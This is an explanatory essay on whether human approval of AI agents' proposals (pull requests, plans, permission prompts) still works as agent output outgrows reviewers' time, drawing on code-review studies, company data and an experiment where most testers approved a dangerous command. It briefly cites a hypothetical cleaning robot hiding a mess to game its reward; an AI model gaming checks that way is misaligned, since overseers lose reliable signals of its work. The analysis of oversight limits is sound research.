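# Can people still approve what AI agents propose when there is too much of it to read?

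## What does it mean for an agent to propose a change rather than apply it?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. Given a one-sentence instruction, it may read forty files, edit six of them, run the tests and write up what it did. Many companies that use agents have them submit this work as a proposal, a change that takes effect only if somebody approves it. The approval step is the point where the agent waits for that decision.

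The arrangement is older than AI. In 1976 Michael Fagan described a formal procedure for inspecting code at IBM that involved planning, preparation and a group meeting. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that this procedure could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. Programmers have since moved to a lighter process in which a colleague reads each change on a screen and leaves comments. Agents now submit their work through the same process. Because it leaves records of proposals, approvals and later failures, most of the evidence on whether approval still works comes from software.

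### One change, from instruction to merge

Suppose an online shop's order-history page has become slow because it loads every order a customer has ever placed. A developer writes a two-sentence request to split the page into batches of fifty orders, newest first, and assigns the task to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. GitHub is a website where developers store shared code and discuss changes to it.

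According to GitHub, Copilot works on a branch, a parallel copy of the code, and can write only to that branch, so it does not change the shared code directly. It produces a diff, a list of the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. Automatic tools scan the new code for security flaws and exposed passwords, and check any newly added libraries against a database of known vulnerabilities. People receive the diff as a pull request (PR), a request to merge the branch into the shared code. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that the purpose of a pull request is to let colleagues comment on a change before it becomes part of the project.

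The reviewer opens the PR and finds a description, the history of edits, the test results and the diff. Suppose he notices that the agent has split up the page that staff use, when the developer meant the one for customers. He says so in a comment that mentions the agent by name, and the agent revises its work. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes this loop. Once he is satisfied, he approves the PR and a person merges it. Customers get the old, slow page until then. Copilot cannot approve or merge its own PR, and the developer who gave the instruction cannot approve it either, so someone else must approve it.

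Whether an agent's change has "taken effect" depends on which branch is being considered. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that when a developer called on Copilot in her own pull request, it would open a second pull request on top of hers, which stayed unchanged until she merged the agent's changes. According to the current documentation, the agent writes directly to the branch of the pull request where somebody mentions it. It therefore applies changes to the developer's branch but still only proposes them for the shared code.

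Nothing in the technology requires approval before a change is applied. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google reviews every change to its main code before it goes in. It also notes that Microsoft's review tool did not stop developers from submitting unapproved changes, and that some open-source projects let trusted contributors commit first and get reviews later.

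### Drafts, plans and permission prompts

The same pattern appears wherever an agent could act but someone wants to approve the action first. For example, an assistant drafts a reply to a customer who complained about the slow page, and an employee reads it and presses send. This is about the easiest case to review, because the whole proposal fits on one screen and the employee probably already knows about the complaint.

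An agent may also submit a plan before it writes any code. A plan is far shorter than the finished work, so it takes less time to read, and a misreading of the task shows up early. But approval covers only what the agent intends to do, and the finished code can differ from the plan. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers who face an oversized agent PR with no plan to ask for a breakdown before commenting.

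A permission prompt is a narrower request still, to approve a single action such as running a command. GitHub has one in the middle of the PR process. By default, the project's automated workflows, which run tests among other things, do not start on Copilot's code until a person clicks a button. The code could do harm once it runs, and those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. This approval step delays the test results, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove it.

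### What approval is supposed to provide

Most obviously, approval lets a reviewer stop a change before it takes effect. If the reviewer rejects the order-history change, no customer sees it. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for doing reviews.

Two sentences of instruction leave a lot open, so the approval step also lets someone who knows the intention correct the work while it is still easy to redo. Checking work against its intention seems to be a growing part of a reviewer's job. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at one large software company about how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI. Of 322 respondents, 56% said they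 now spend more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

Proposing a change also raises the question of who answers for the result. Copilot's edits list the agent as author and the developer who requested them as co-author, so the record shows who requested the work as well as who approved it. Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, and OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, both require human review of every PR. Their guidelines cite human responsibility as well as security, according to Newman and colleagues.

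The last purpose of review is to spread knowledge of what has changed, which has little to do with finding faults. Managers in the Microsoft study did not want anyone to be able to change the code "secretly". The early Google employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand.

Approving a change without reading it achieves very little of this. The reviewer's name goes on the record, but he can't correct what he hasn't seen, he learns nothing, and he has no basis for using his veto. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". That is slightly too strong, since an investigator will at least know whom to ask afterwards.

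So the safeguard works only if someone reads the proposal and would notice any fault in it. The catch rate, the share of faulty proposals that a reviewer stops, depends on how many proposals he reads and how often he spots the faults in them. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer who reads 60% of proposals and spots the fault in half of the faulty ones he reads will stop 30% of all faulty proposals, if faults are as common in the proposals he skips as in those he reads.

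The second condition was in doubt long before agents. When Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by type, only 78 (14%) concerned defects. Most of those pointed out simple logic errors, and five were about security. Nobody counted the defects in the code, so these figures don't show what share reviewers caught, and a change without defects gives reviewers none to report. But interviewees complained that some reviewers comment on formatting and miss the real mistakes. *The End of Code Review* cites this study and a later Microsoft study, which concluded that reviews do not find deep defects, as grounds for letting agents replace human inspection.

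Bacchelli and Bird drew a different lesson. Their reviewers said that understanding the change was their main challenge, and that finding defects took more understanding than any other purpose of review. Some 91% said they take longer to review unfamiliar files. On this reading, people can find deeper faults, but only with background knowledge and more time than a quick look allows. That matters for agents, whose work often looks finished. GitHub's guide warns of code that compiles, passes every test and is still wrong, and one of its examples is an off-by-one error in splitting a list into pages. In the invented shop, that would mean losing one order between each batch of fifty and the next. A reviewer would probably miss the error by skimming the diff, and would have to follow the fifty-first order through the code to find it.

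### Too hard to judge, or too much to read

AI safety researchers ran into a similar shortage when considering how to train AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that cleans offices. The proper test of its work would be how happy the user is after inspecting the result for a few hours. Users can't do that for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can score well on that by covering up a mess. The paper uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting safe behaviour when the proper test takes too long to run often. Much of what it suggests for this problem concerns how to use limited oversight. One proposed experiment would show the system its reward on only a random 10% of attempts, to test whether it still learns nearly as quickly.

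The same paper also considers having a human check potentially unsafe actions before the agent takes them, which is more or less a permission prompt. It expects problems with this because the agent might need to take too many such actions, or take them too fast for people to judge.

Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The emphasis had moved to the supervisor's lack of ability, which more hours may not fix. Later writing often uses this sense. For example, the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses evaluation that still works once models reach broadly human-level performance. Another survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), takes a wider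 view and traces scalable oversight both to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and to the complexity of what people have to evaluate. In this wider sense, scalable oversight covers any method for supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves, whether because the work is too hard or because there is too much of it.

A rough way to tell difficulty from volume is to imagine giving the reviewer unlimited time. The problem is volume if she could then judge the proposal, and difficulty if she still could not, for example because the change relies on cryptography that she doesn't know and can't learn from the material provided. The missing order in the shop is a volume problem, because any competent developer would find it in an afternoon spent on that one PR.

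Volume and difficulty are not always separate problems. In one task, Bowman and colleagues asked participants questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes and a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes. They could easily have understood the stories with more time, so the researchers were using volume as a stand-in for difficulty. People with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone, though the results come from four participants per task. Difficulty also makes volume harder to manage, because a harder change takes longer to read and leaves less time for the next one.

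For ordinary agent proposals, volume seems to be the more pressing problem. The median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At ten minutes per agent PR, the routine in GitHub's guide, that is enough time for 36 to 60 PRs, with none left for those that need an afternoon. According to the same guide, one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. If each session ends in a PR, five such mornings would produce 60 PRs, enough to fill a colleague's reviewing time for the week.

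Bodkin and colleagues claim that in laboratories that use AI to do AI research, the quantity of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They also say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of such output. They have some reason to see this gap as wide, since they are proposing a remedy for it, but the definitions above do suggest that researchers have lately given more thought to difficulty than to volume.

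### What can give way

If agents submit *N* proposals a week, and people read a share *f* of them at *m* minutes each, then *f* × *N* × *m* cannot exceed the minutes those people have that week. More reviewers would raise that limit but cost money. Without them, once the limit is reached, agents have to submit fewer proposals, people have to read a smaller share or spend less time on each, or something other than a person has to do the reading.

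People can review less of the output by reading only the risky changes or a random sample, or by letting changes take effect and checking some of them afterwards. *The Oversight Game* (2025) separates the question of when to apply oversight from how to make it effective, because oversight takes resources.

Reviewers can work faster with summaries or automatic tools that fix small errors before a person looks. But if they spend too few minutes, they would no longer notice the missing order, even though they are still reading in a sense.

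One way to reduce the reading is to have agents and their users produce less, or at least submit less. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study rated moving review work back to pull request authors among the most helpful strategies, for instance through a check before the pull request goes out.

Teams can also let something other than a person review the changes. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code. Newman and colleagues contrast this rule with those of Debian and OWASP. GitHub offers a milder version, announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), which lets an approval from its AI reviewer count toward the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators choose which files it covers. GitHub's documentation for the coding agent still says that a human must review and merge the agent's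 pull requests.

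## Has agent output outgrown human review?

If twenty reviewers each spend 90 minutes a day on review and need 15 minutes per change, they can read 120 changes a day. Ninety minutes is realistic because it adds up to seven and a half hours over a five-day week, and the median developer surveyed by Newman and colleagues reported 6 to 10 hours.

Now suppose agents raise the number of changes to 360 a day while the team stays the same size. Reviewers who open every change have 5 minutes for each. If they stick to 15 minutes, they read 120 changes and leave two thirds unread. If the rules forbid merging anything unread, the other 240 have to wait. By the end of the week the queue holds 1,200 changes, which would take the whole team ten working days to clear even if the agents stopped.

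A team can also mix these outcomes, for example by spending 10 minutes on half of the changes and none on the rest. Any of these outcomes should be visible in the team's records. Hurried reviewers probably write fewer comments, skipped reviews leave merged changes with no reviewer's name on them, and a queue makes changes wait longer. Records from at least a few software companies show what has happened there.

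### A company that set out to double its output

The fullest records come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. The company employs several hundred engineers and sets no limit on spending for AI coding tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged PRs per engineer per month. The company gave the researchers its PR history and AI usage logs from January 2024 to April 2026, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 PRs, excluding those opened by bots.

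He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly PRs before and after that developer started using AI tools, relative to developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Because everyone received the target on the same day, simply comparing the months before and after June 2025 would have mixed the effect of AI with everything else that changed. Suppose every developer responded to the target by splitting work into smaller pieces, which raised PR counts by 10%. If a developer who had just started using AI submitted 30% more, the method would attribute only the extra 20 percentage points to AI. Of the 564 developers with at least three active months, 451 started using the tools and 113 never did.

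He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by about 12% at first after they took up AI and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The method assumes that these developers would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption, but they chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, neither significant at the 5% level.

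Whatever its cause, the increase in PRs doubled the load per reviewer. By April 2026, the company's PR volume was 3.1 times its level in January to April 2025. The average active developer had gone from 21.2 PRs a month to 44.3, about 2.1 times as many, which implies that the number of active developers also grew by roughly half. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so their number kept pace with the number of authors but not with how much each author submitted.

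Even that understates how much there was to read, because the PRs also got longer. The median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers therefore probably didn't reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller PRs.

### What gave way

He and colleagues tracked the time within which nine in ten merged PRs went from first commit to merge. It rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. The overall wait fell because fewer PRs received a substantive review, one in which a person wrote at least one comment, and not because reviewers had caught up. For PRs that did receive such a review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose sharply. Late in the period, the company also began sending some PRs through AI review and automatic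 approval.

The table below gives the share of PRs that received each kind of review. A silent approval has no comment from the reviewer. The last column multiplies each change in share by the 3.1-fold growth in volume.

| Review recorded on the PR | Share at the start | Share at the end | Implied growth in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| Substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% | 1.7 times |
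| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% | 3.1 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% | 14 times |

The last column is correct only if the shares and the volume start from the same period. The volume figure is relative to early 2025, but He and colleagues don't date the starting shares. If 15% of PRs in early 2025 had no human review, rather than 11%, their number would have grown six- to sevenfold instead of ninefold.

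Direct counts by He and colleagues provide a check on whether the periods roughly match. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, the table implies that substantive reviews per reviewer rose by only about a tenth, while silent approvals per reviewer doubled. In the direct counts, the median reviewer gave about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. These results are close enough that the ninefold figure is probably not far off.

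The typical reviewer seems to have done about three reviews with comments a month, however many PRs arrived. Almost all the extra PRs were either approved without comment or bypassed human reviewers. The company ended up with a review queue, less attention to each change and unread changes at the same time.

Part of this has innocent explanations. A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the small mistakes. Even when a PR has no reviewer, the developer who instructed the agent may have read the code before submitting it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of research on coding agents, cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 agent sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits, and users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back in 44% of turns. People may therefore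 do a good deal of checking before a proposal exists. But the company has lost the second person, who did not write the instruction and is more likely to notice that it was misunderstood.

Reviewers also don't seem to have given AI-written PRs lighter reviews. The company labels PRs that it attributes to AI, and by the end about 90% carried the label. He and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, labelled PRs were about as likely as unlabelled ones to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

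### What flat revert rates can show

The share of PRs that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly after the cut. Such a large cut should have raised that share if human review had been stopping many serious faults and nothing had taken its place. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, and the figures support that limited conclusion.

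They support little beyond it, because a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than patch it. A team that reads less of its code may be slower to notice and trace faults. In the online shop from the previous section, the order missing between two batches would not cause a crash, and the change would stay in place until a customer complained.

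Agents also make patching take less effort, which might lead developers to revert less often. The number of bug-fix PRs per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all PRs and 1.4 times for reverts. Developers may be letting more faults through and patching them afterwards, or they may be clearing a backlog of old bugs. The study had no issue-tracker data to tell these apart.

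In one test, PR authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the week after merging an AI-labelled PR than after merging other PRs. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, so they seem to have been more active in general, not just repairing mistakes. This is somewhat reassuring, although the test misses repairs by other people and faults that surface more than two weeks later.

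A revert rate also measures only reverts per PR, while customers are affected by the total number of failures. PR volume rose 3.1 times, so at a constant revert rate the company would have had 3.1 times as many reverts to deal with.

If the flat revert rate does mean that about the same proportion of faults got through, AI reviewers might have caught what people used to catch, or the skipped PRs might have been the safe ones. It's also possible that human reviewers never caught many faults, which would fit Bacchelli and Bird's finding that few of the comments they sorted concerned defects. These explanations have very different implications for the value of approval, and revert rates can't show which is right.

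Other evidence suggests that the average agent PR is no worse than a human one. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared PRs from five coding agents with human PRs in popular repositories. The agents' PRs contained security smells, patterns that often point to a weakness, no more often than human PRs, and needed no more follow-up work per line. The paper suggests that agents may write conservative, template-like code, or that people may give them small, well-specified tasks. If the second explanation is right, the result may not last as people give agents bigger tasks. Even if the fault rate stays constant, more changes will mean more faults.

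### Longer changes and longer waits elsewhere

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports similar pressure on a much larger scale. Diffs per developer per month rose 51% in a year, and the paper attributes over 80% of that rise to agents. Over the same year, the number of significant lines in each diff that a human landed (Meta's word for merged) rose 105.9%. If the two figures describe roughly the same diffs, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. Most of that growth comes from longer diffs, so the number of diffs alone understates it.

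Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. Adams and colleagues don't say how far the share fell, so the drop could have been small or large. They all work at Meta, and their paper introduces a system that reviews and merges low-risk diffs automatically, so they had reason to stress the backlog. Still, a company would be unlikely to build such a system if its reviewers were comfortably keeping up.

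Other industry figures suggest the same but are harder to check. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million PRs a month in June 2026. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells analytics about developers' work. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the period of highest use, median time in review was 441.5% higher, or more than five times as long, and 31.3% more PRs were merged without any review.

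Treude and Baltes give a reason for caution about that last figure, which also applies to He and colleagues' shares. Developers have begun to review changes inside their conversations with an agent, where they can ask it to explain or revise the code. A PR merged after such a conversation may carry no comments, so a researcher would count it as unreviewed. Zed, which makes a code editor, went further and turned PRs off for one of its own projects, where 33 people had committed 570 changes by mid-September 2026. Some of the apparent decline in review may therefore be review that has moved elsewhere, but none of the researchers measured how much.

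### How much code the AI laboratories leave to AI

Bodkin and colleagues collected figures from AI companies, which report some of the highest shares of AI-written code. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a figure of 80% in an interview. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. These companies all sell AI and reported the figures themselves. The figures also may not measure the same thing, since Anthropic counts merged code and Google counts new code.

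These percentages don't show how much code goes unread. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of PRs carried the AI label, but people still reviewed 68% of all PRs. Pichai implied that engineers approve everything, but he didn't say how closely they read it. A company could also reach 80% without producing more code than before, in which case its reviewers would have no more to read.

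Anthropic expects human review to hold back AI development if Claude produces code faster than people can check it. It also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. Claude leads a task when it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could do all three without understanding the work.

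Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One researcher's habits don't show how much a company reviews, but no better evidence is public. Bodkin and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic publish how often people intervene in agents' work, but no leading laboratory publishes a measure of whether its staff understand the results.

### Open-source projects that have kept up

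The best evidence against a general shortage comes from Bodkin and colleagues' data, though they present it as a sign of declining attention. They examined 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024, when none of their detection methods found any AI-written PRs, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged PR as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its opening.

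The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, yet the review rate for pull requests without detectable AI use stayed near 80%. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more active committers.

Human review did fall sharply for one group, the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 PRs in a single quarter. That volume suggests that their owners use automation, and Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts fleet operators. People reviewed about half of their merged PRs in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026, though the decline was smaller in repositories that were active throughout. Over the same period, fleet operators' share of all merged PRs rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

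Adding up the monthly figures shows that people reviewed 76% of merged PRs in early 2024 and 69% in the second quarter of 2026. Without the fleet operators, the rate is 77% in both periods. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes from a few dozen accounts, and nobody checked how much of their code AI wrote. In these projects, the shortage of review seems to come less from a general flood of PRs than from a decision to let certain accounts merge without human review.

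By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate on PRs without detectable AI use, and to 36% on PRs with it. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

Much of the fall in comments per line comes from longer PRs, though. The average reviewed PR without detectable AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while its comments fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Comments thus fell by about a quarter per PR but by more than half per line. PRs with AI use averaged about 770 lines in June 2026 and also received about 1.1 comments each. Reviewers seem to leave about one comment on a PR almost regardless of its length. The line counts include generated files, which reviewers reasonably skip, so some of the missing comments were probably never needed.

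The steady review rate also leaves out the PRs that projects did not merge. In early 2024, about 75% of PRs merged within eight weeks. By the second quarter of 2026, only about 57% did, and the number left unmerged had grown roughly sevenfold, to over 120,000 in the quarter. Some of the difference comes from the sample, which had more than twice as many active repositories by then. Maintainers may also have read many of these PRs and turned them down. But the pattern is what one would expect if maintainers protected the quality of review by letting more submissions wait. Treude and Baltes report that maintainers of the programming language Rust counted 1,281 open PRs.

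An open-source project can do this because it has no obligation to outsiders. A company whose managers have promised to double the number of merged PRs can't easily leave 40% of its PRs waiting. That may be why the company He and colleagues studied cut human review instead.

### How far the shortage extends

That company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited budgets, a public target and many new repositories. Developers who took up AI submitted 44% more PRs in its newer repositories but only about 12% more in those from before 2022, and the 12% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Teams that mostly maintain old code may not have seen much of an increase yet.

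Bhati cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, which estimated that autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think that human and organisational steps, which did not speed up as much, hold releases back. If so, human review still limits what reaches users in many places, and the shortage of review leads to delays rather than unread code. However, each release may contain many more changes than before, so the number of releases may understate the growth in code that reaches users.

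Agent output has outgrown human review in companies that use agents heavily, but many open-source projects have kept up their rate of review for the changes they merge. The difference seems to depend partly on whether people are willing to leave proposals waiting.

All of these figures come from software, and none of the studies counts the drafts, plans or other proposals that agents make in ordinary office work, though the same arithmetic would apply there. An employee who has an hour a day and needs two minutes for each drafted reply can read thirty, and an assistant can easily write three hundred. A shortage of review time would be harder to detect in an office than in a code repository, because a mail program that records when the employee sent a reply may not record whether she read the draft first.

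## Do people still catch errors when they approve many proposals?

Records of approvals and reverts can't show how often reviewers catch errors. Measuring that requires giving reviewers a proposal with a known fault and counting how many of them stop it. Anthropic published a test of this kind for its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

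Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, a model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
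|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a human or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%). That is 6 more than the classifier alone and 800 more than the human alone.

Human approval might still be useful if people caught commands that the classifier missed. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They caught 6, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

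Human testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same people before and after they got tired. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester would see the command. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, they may have been less careful from the start.

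In any case, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the early group, they would have stopped about 179 commands and still approved about 874.

With this many testers, chance alone could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The study's source and setting raise bigger doubts. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the study to explain why the classifier was becoming the default for many users, so it had an interest in a low human score. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so developers with a real database at stake might check more carefully.

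Catch rates also mean little without false-alarm rates, since a person who refused every command would catch all the harmful ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of Anthropic employees' real commands, but gives no comparable figure for people.

The catch rate for diffs could be higher or lower than the 13.6% for commands, and this experiment doesn't show which. A command may fit on one line, and anyone who knows the syntax can see that it deletes a folder, while a fault like the online shop's missing order takes far longer to find. But someone reviewing a pull request has usually set aside time for it and knows that finding faults is part of the job.

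Warning a second group of testers that one command would be dangerous would have helped show whether people missed the danger because they weren't paying attention or because they didn't know enough to recognize it. Without that group, the experiment measures what people notice while they are trying to get something else done. This is a fair test of how many people use permission prompts, but not of careful review. Anthropic wrote that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually. Its August article still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

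### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in an earlier article) and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. But it also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which careful users would also approve, so the high rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking.

Suppose a careful user would refuse one prompt in a hundred. Someone who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake approves 99%, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The approval rate therefore mostly reflects how many prompts were harmless. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted are ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because people should have refused every swapped command, so an approval rate of 86% is clearly bad.

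Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission prompts, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent proposes. But the gap between the two rates doesn't directly measure how carefully people read, because a plan contains far more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because he has thought of a better approach. He also already has opinions about what he wants built, whereas a permission prompt interrupts him with a question about a technical step.

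The steps people take to avoid prompts are stronger evidence that they tire of them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so those sessions have no approval step.

### Searching for something rare

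Psychologists have studied a similar task for decades, because airport screeners and radiologists also search through images that are mostly harmless. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

Those figures come from a follow-up by Fleck and Mitroff, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, which tested whether people fail to see rare targets or see them but answer too fast. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half worked under the usual rules, and their miss rate rose from 10% when half the displays contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their miss rates were 4% and 10%, a difference too small to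 be statistically significant with only ten people. Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which the observer noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent".

If hasty clicks on permission prompts are slips of the same kind, giving people a few seconds to cancel an approval would let them correct some of these mistakes. This seems less promising for diffs, because reading a diff is closer to reading a medical scan than to the task in the experiment. Observers in the experiment answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their explanation applied to radiologists.

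*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader explanation, based on 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separates sensitivity, or how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, or how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence (a standardised effect of 1.80, which is very large), but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. A reviewer who rarely sees dangerous commands can still tell them from harmless ones, but needs more evidence before reporting one.

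Radiologists and security officers shifted their criterion about as much as novices did, with no significant difference between the groups. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80. The smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Such feedback is rare in many real jobs, so Caruso and colleagues suspect that laboratory experiments overestimate the problem there. Nobody tells people who approve an agent's commands that they were right, but each command that runs without trouble may feel like confirmation.

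How often people miss a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer might see a questionable command every week but go years without seeing one that posts a confidential file on a public site.

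Unlike these observers, Anthropic's testers did not know that there was something to find, which may be partly why they missed 86% of the commands rather than 30%.

People's attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This would help explain why the testers' catch rate was so low after 50 prompts. It fits less well with the finding by Caruso and colleagues, because inattention should make people worse at detecting targets, not just more cautious about reporting them. Mind wandering and caution may each cause misses in different tasks.

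Attempts to fix the problem have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that one group of researchers tried, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. People detected rare targets more often only when they were given short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, which also raised false alarms.

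*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reported that people missed fewer targets when the experimenters planted known targets throughout the task and gave feedback on how people had done. People improved mostly at finding the kind of target the experimenters had planted. A company could similarly show users fake dangerous commands and tell them afterwards how they did, but users would probably improve mainly at spotting commands like the fake ones.

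### Relying on an automatic check

A person reviewing an agent's work can usually also consult signals such as passing tests, the agent's description of the change or a comment from an AI reviewer. These signals can help, but reviewers can also rely on them instead of checking the work themselves. Psychologists call two resulting errors automation bias: missing a problem because an automatic aid did not report it, and following the aid's wrong advice when other information contradicts it.

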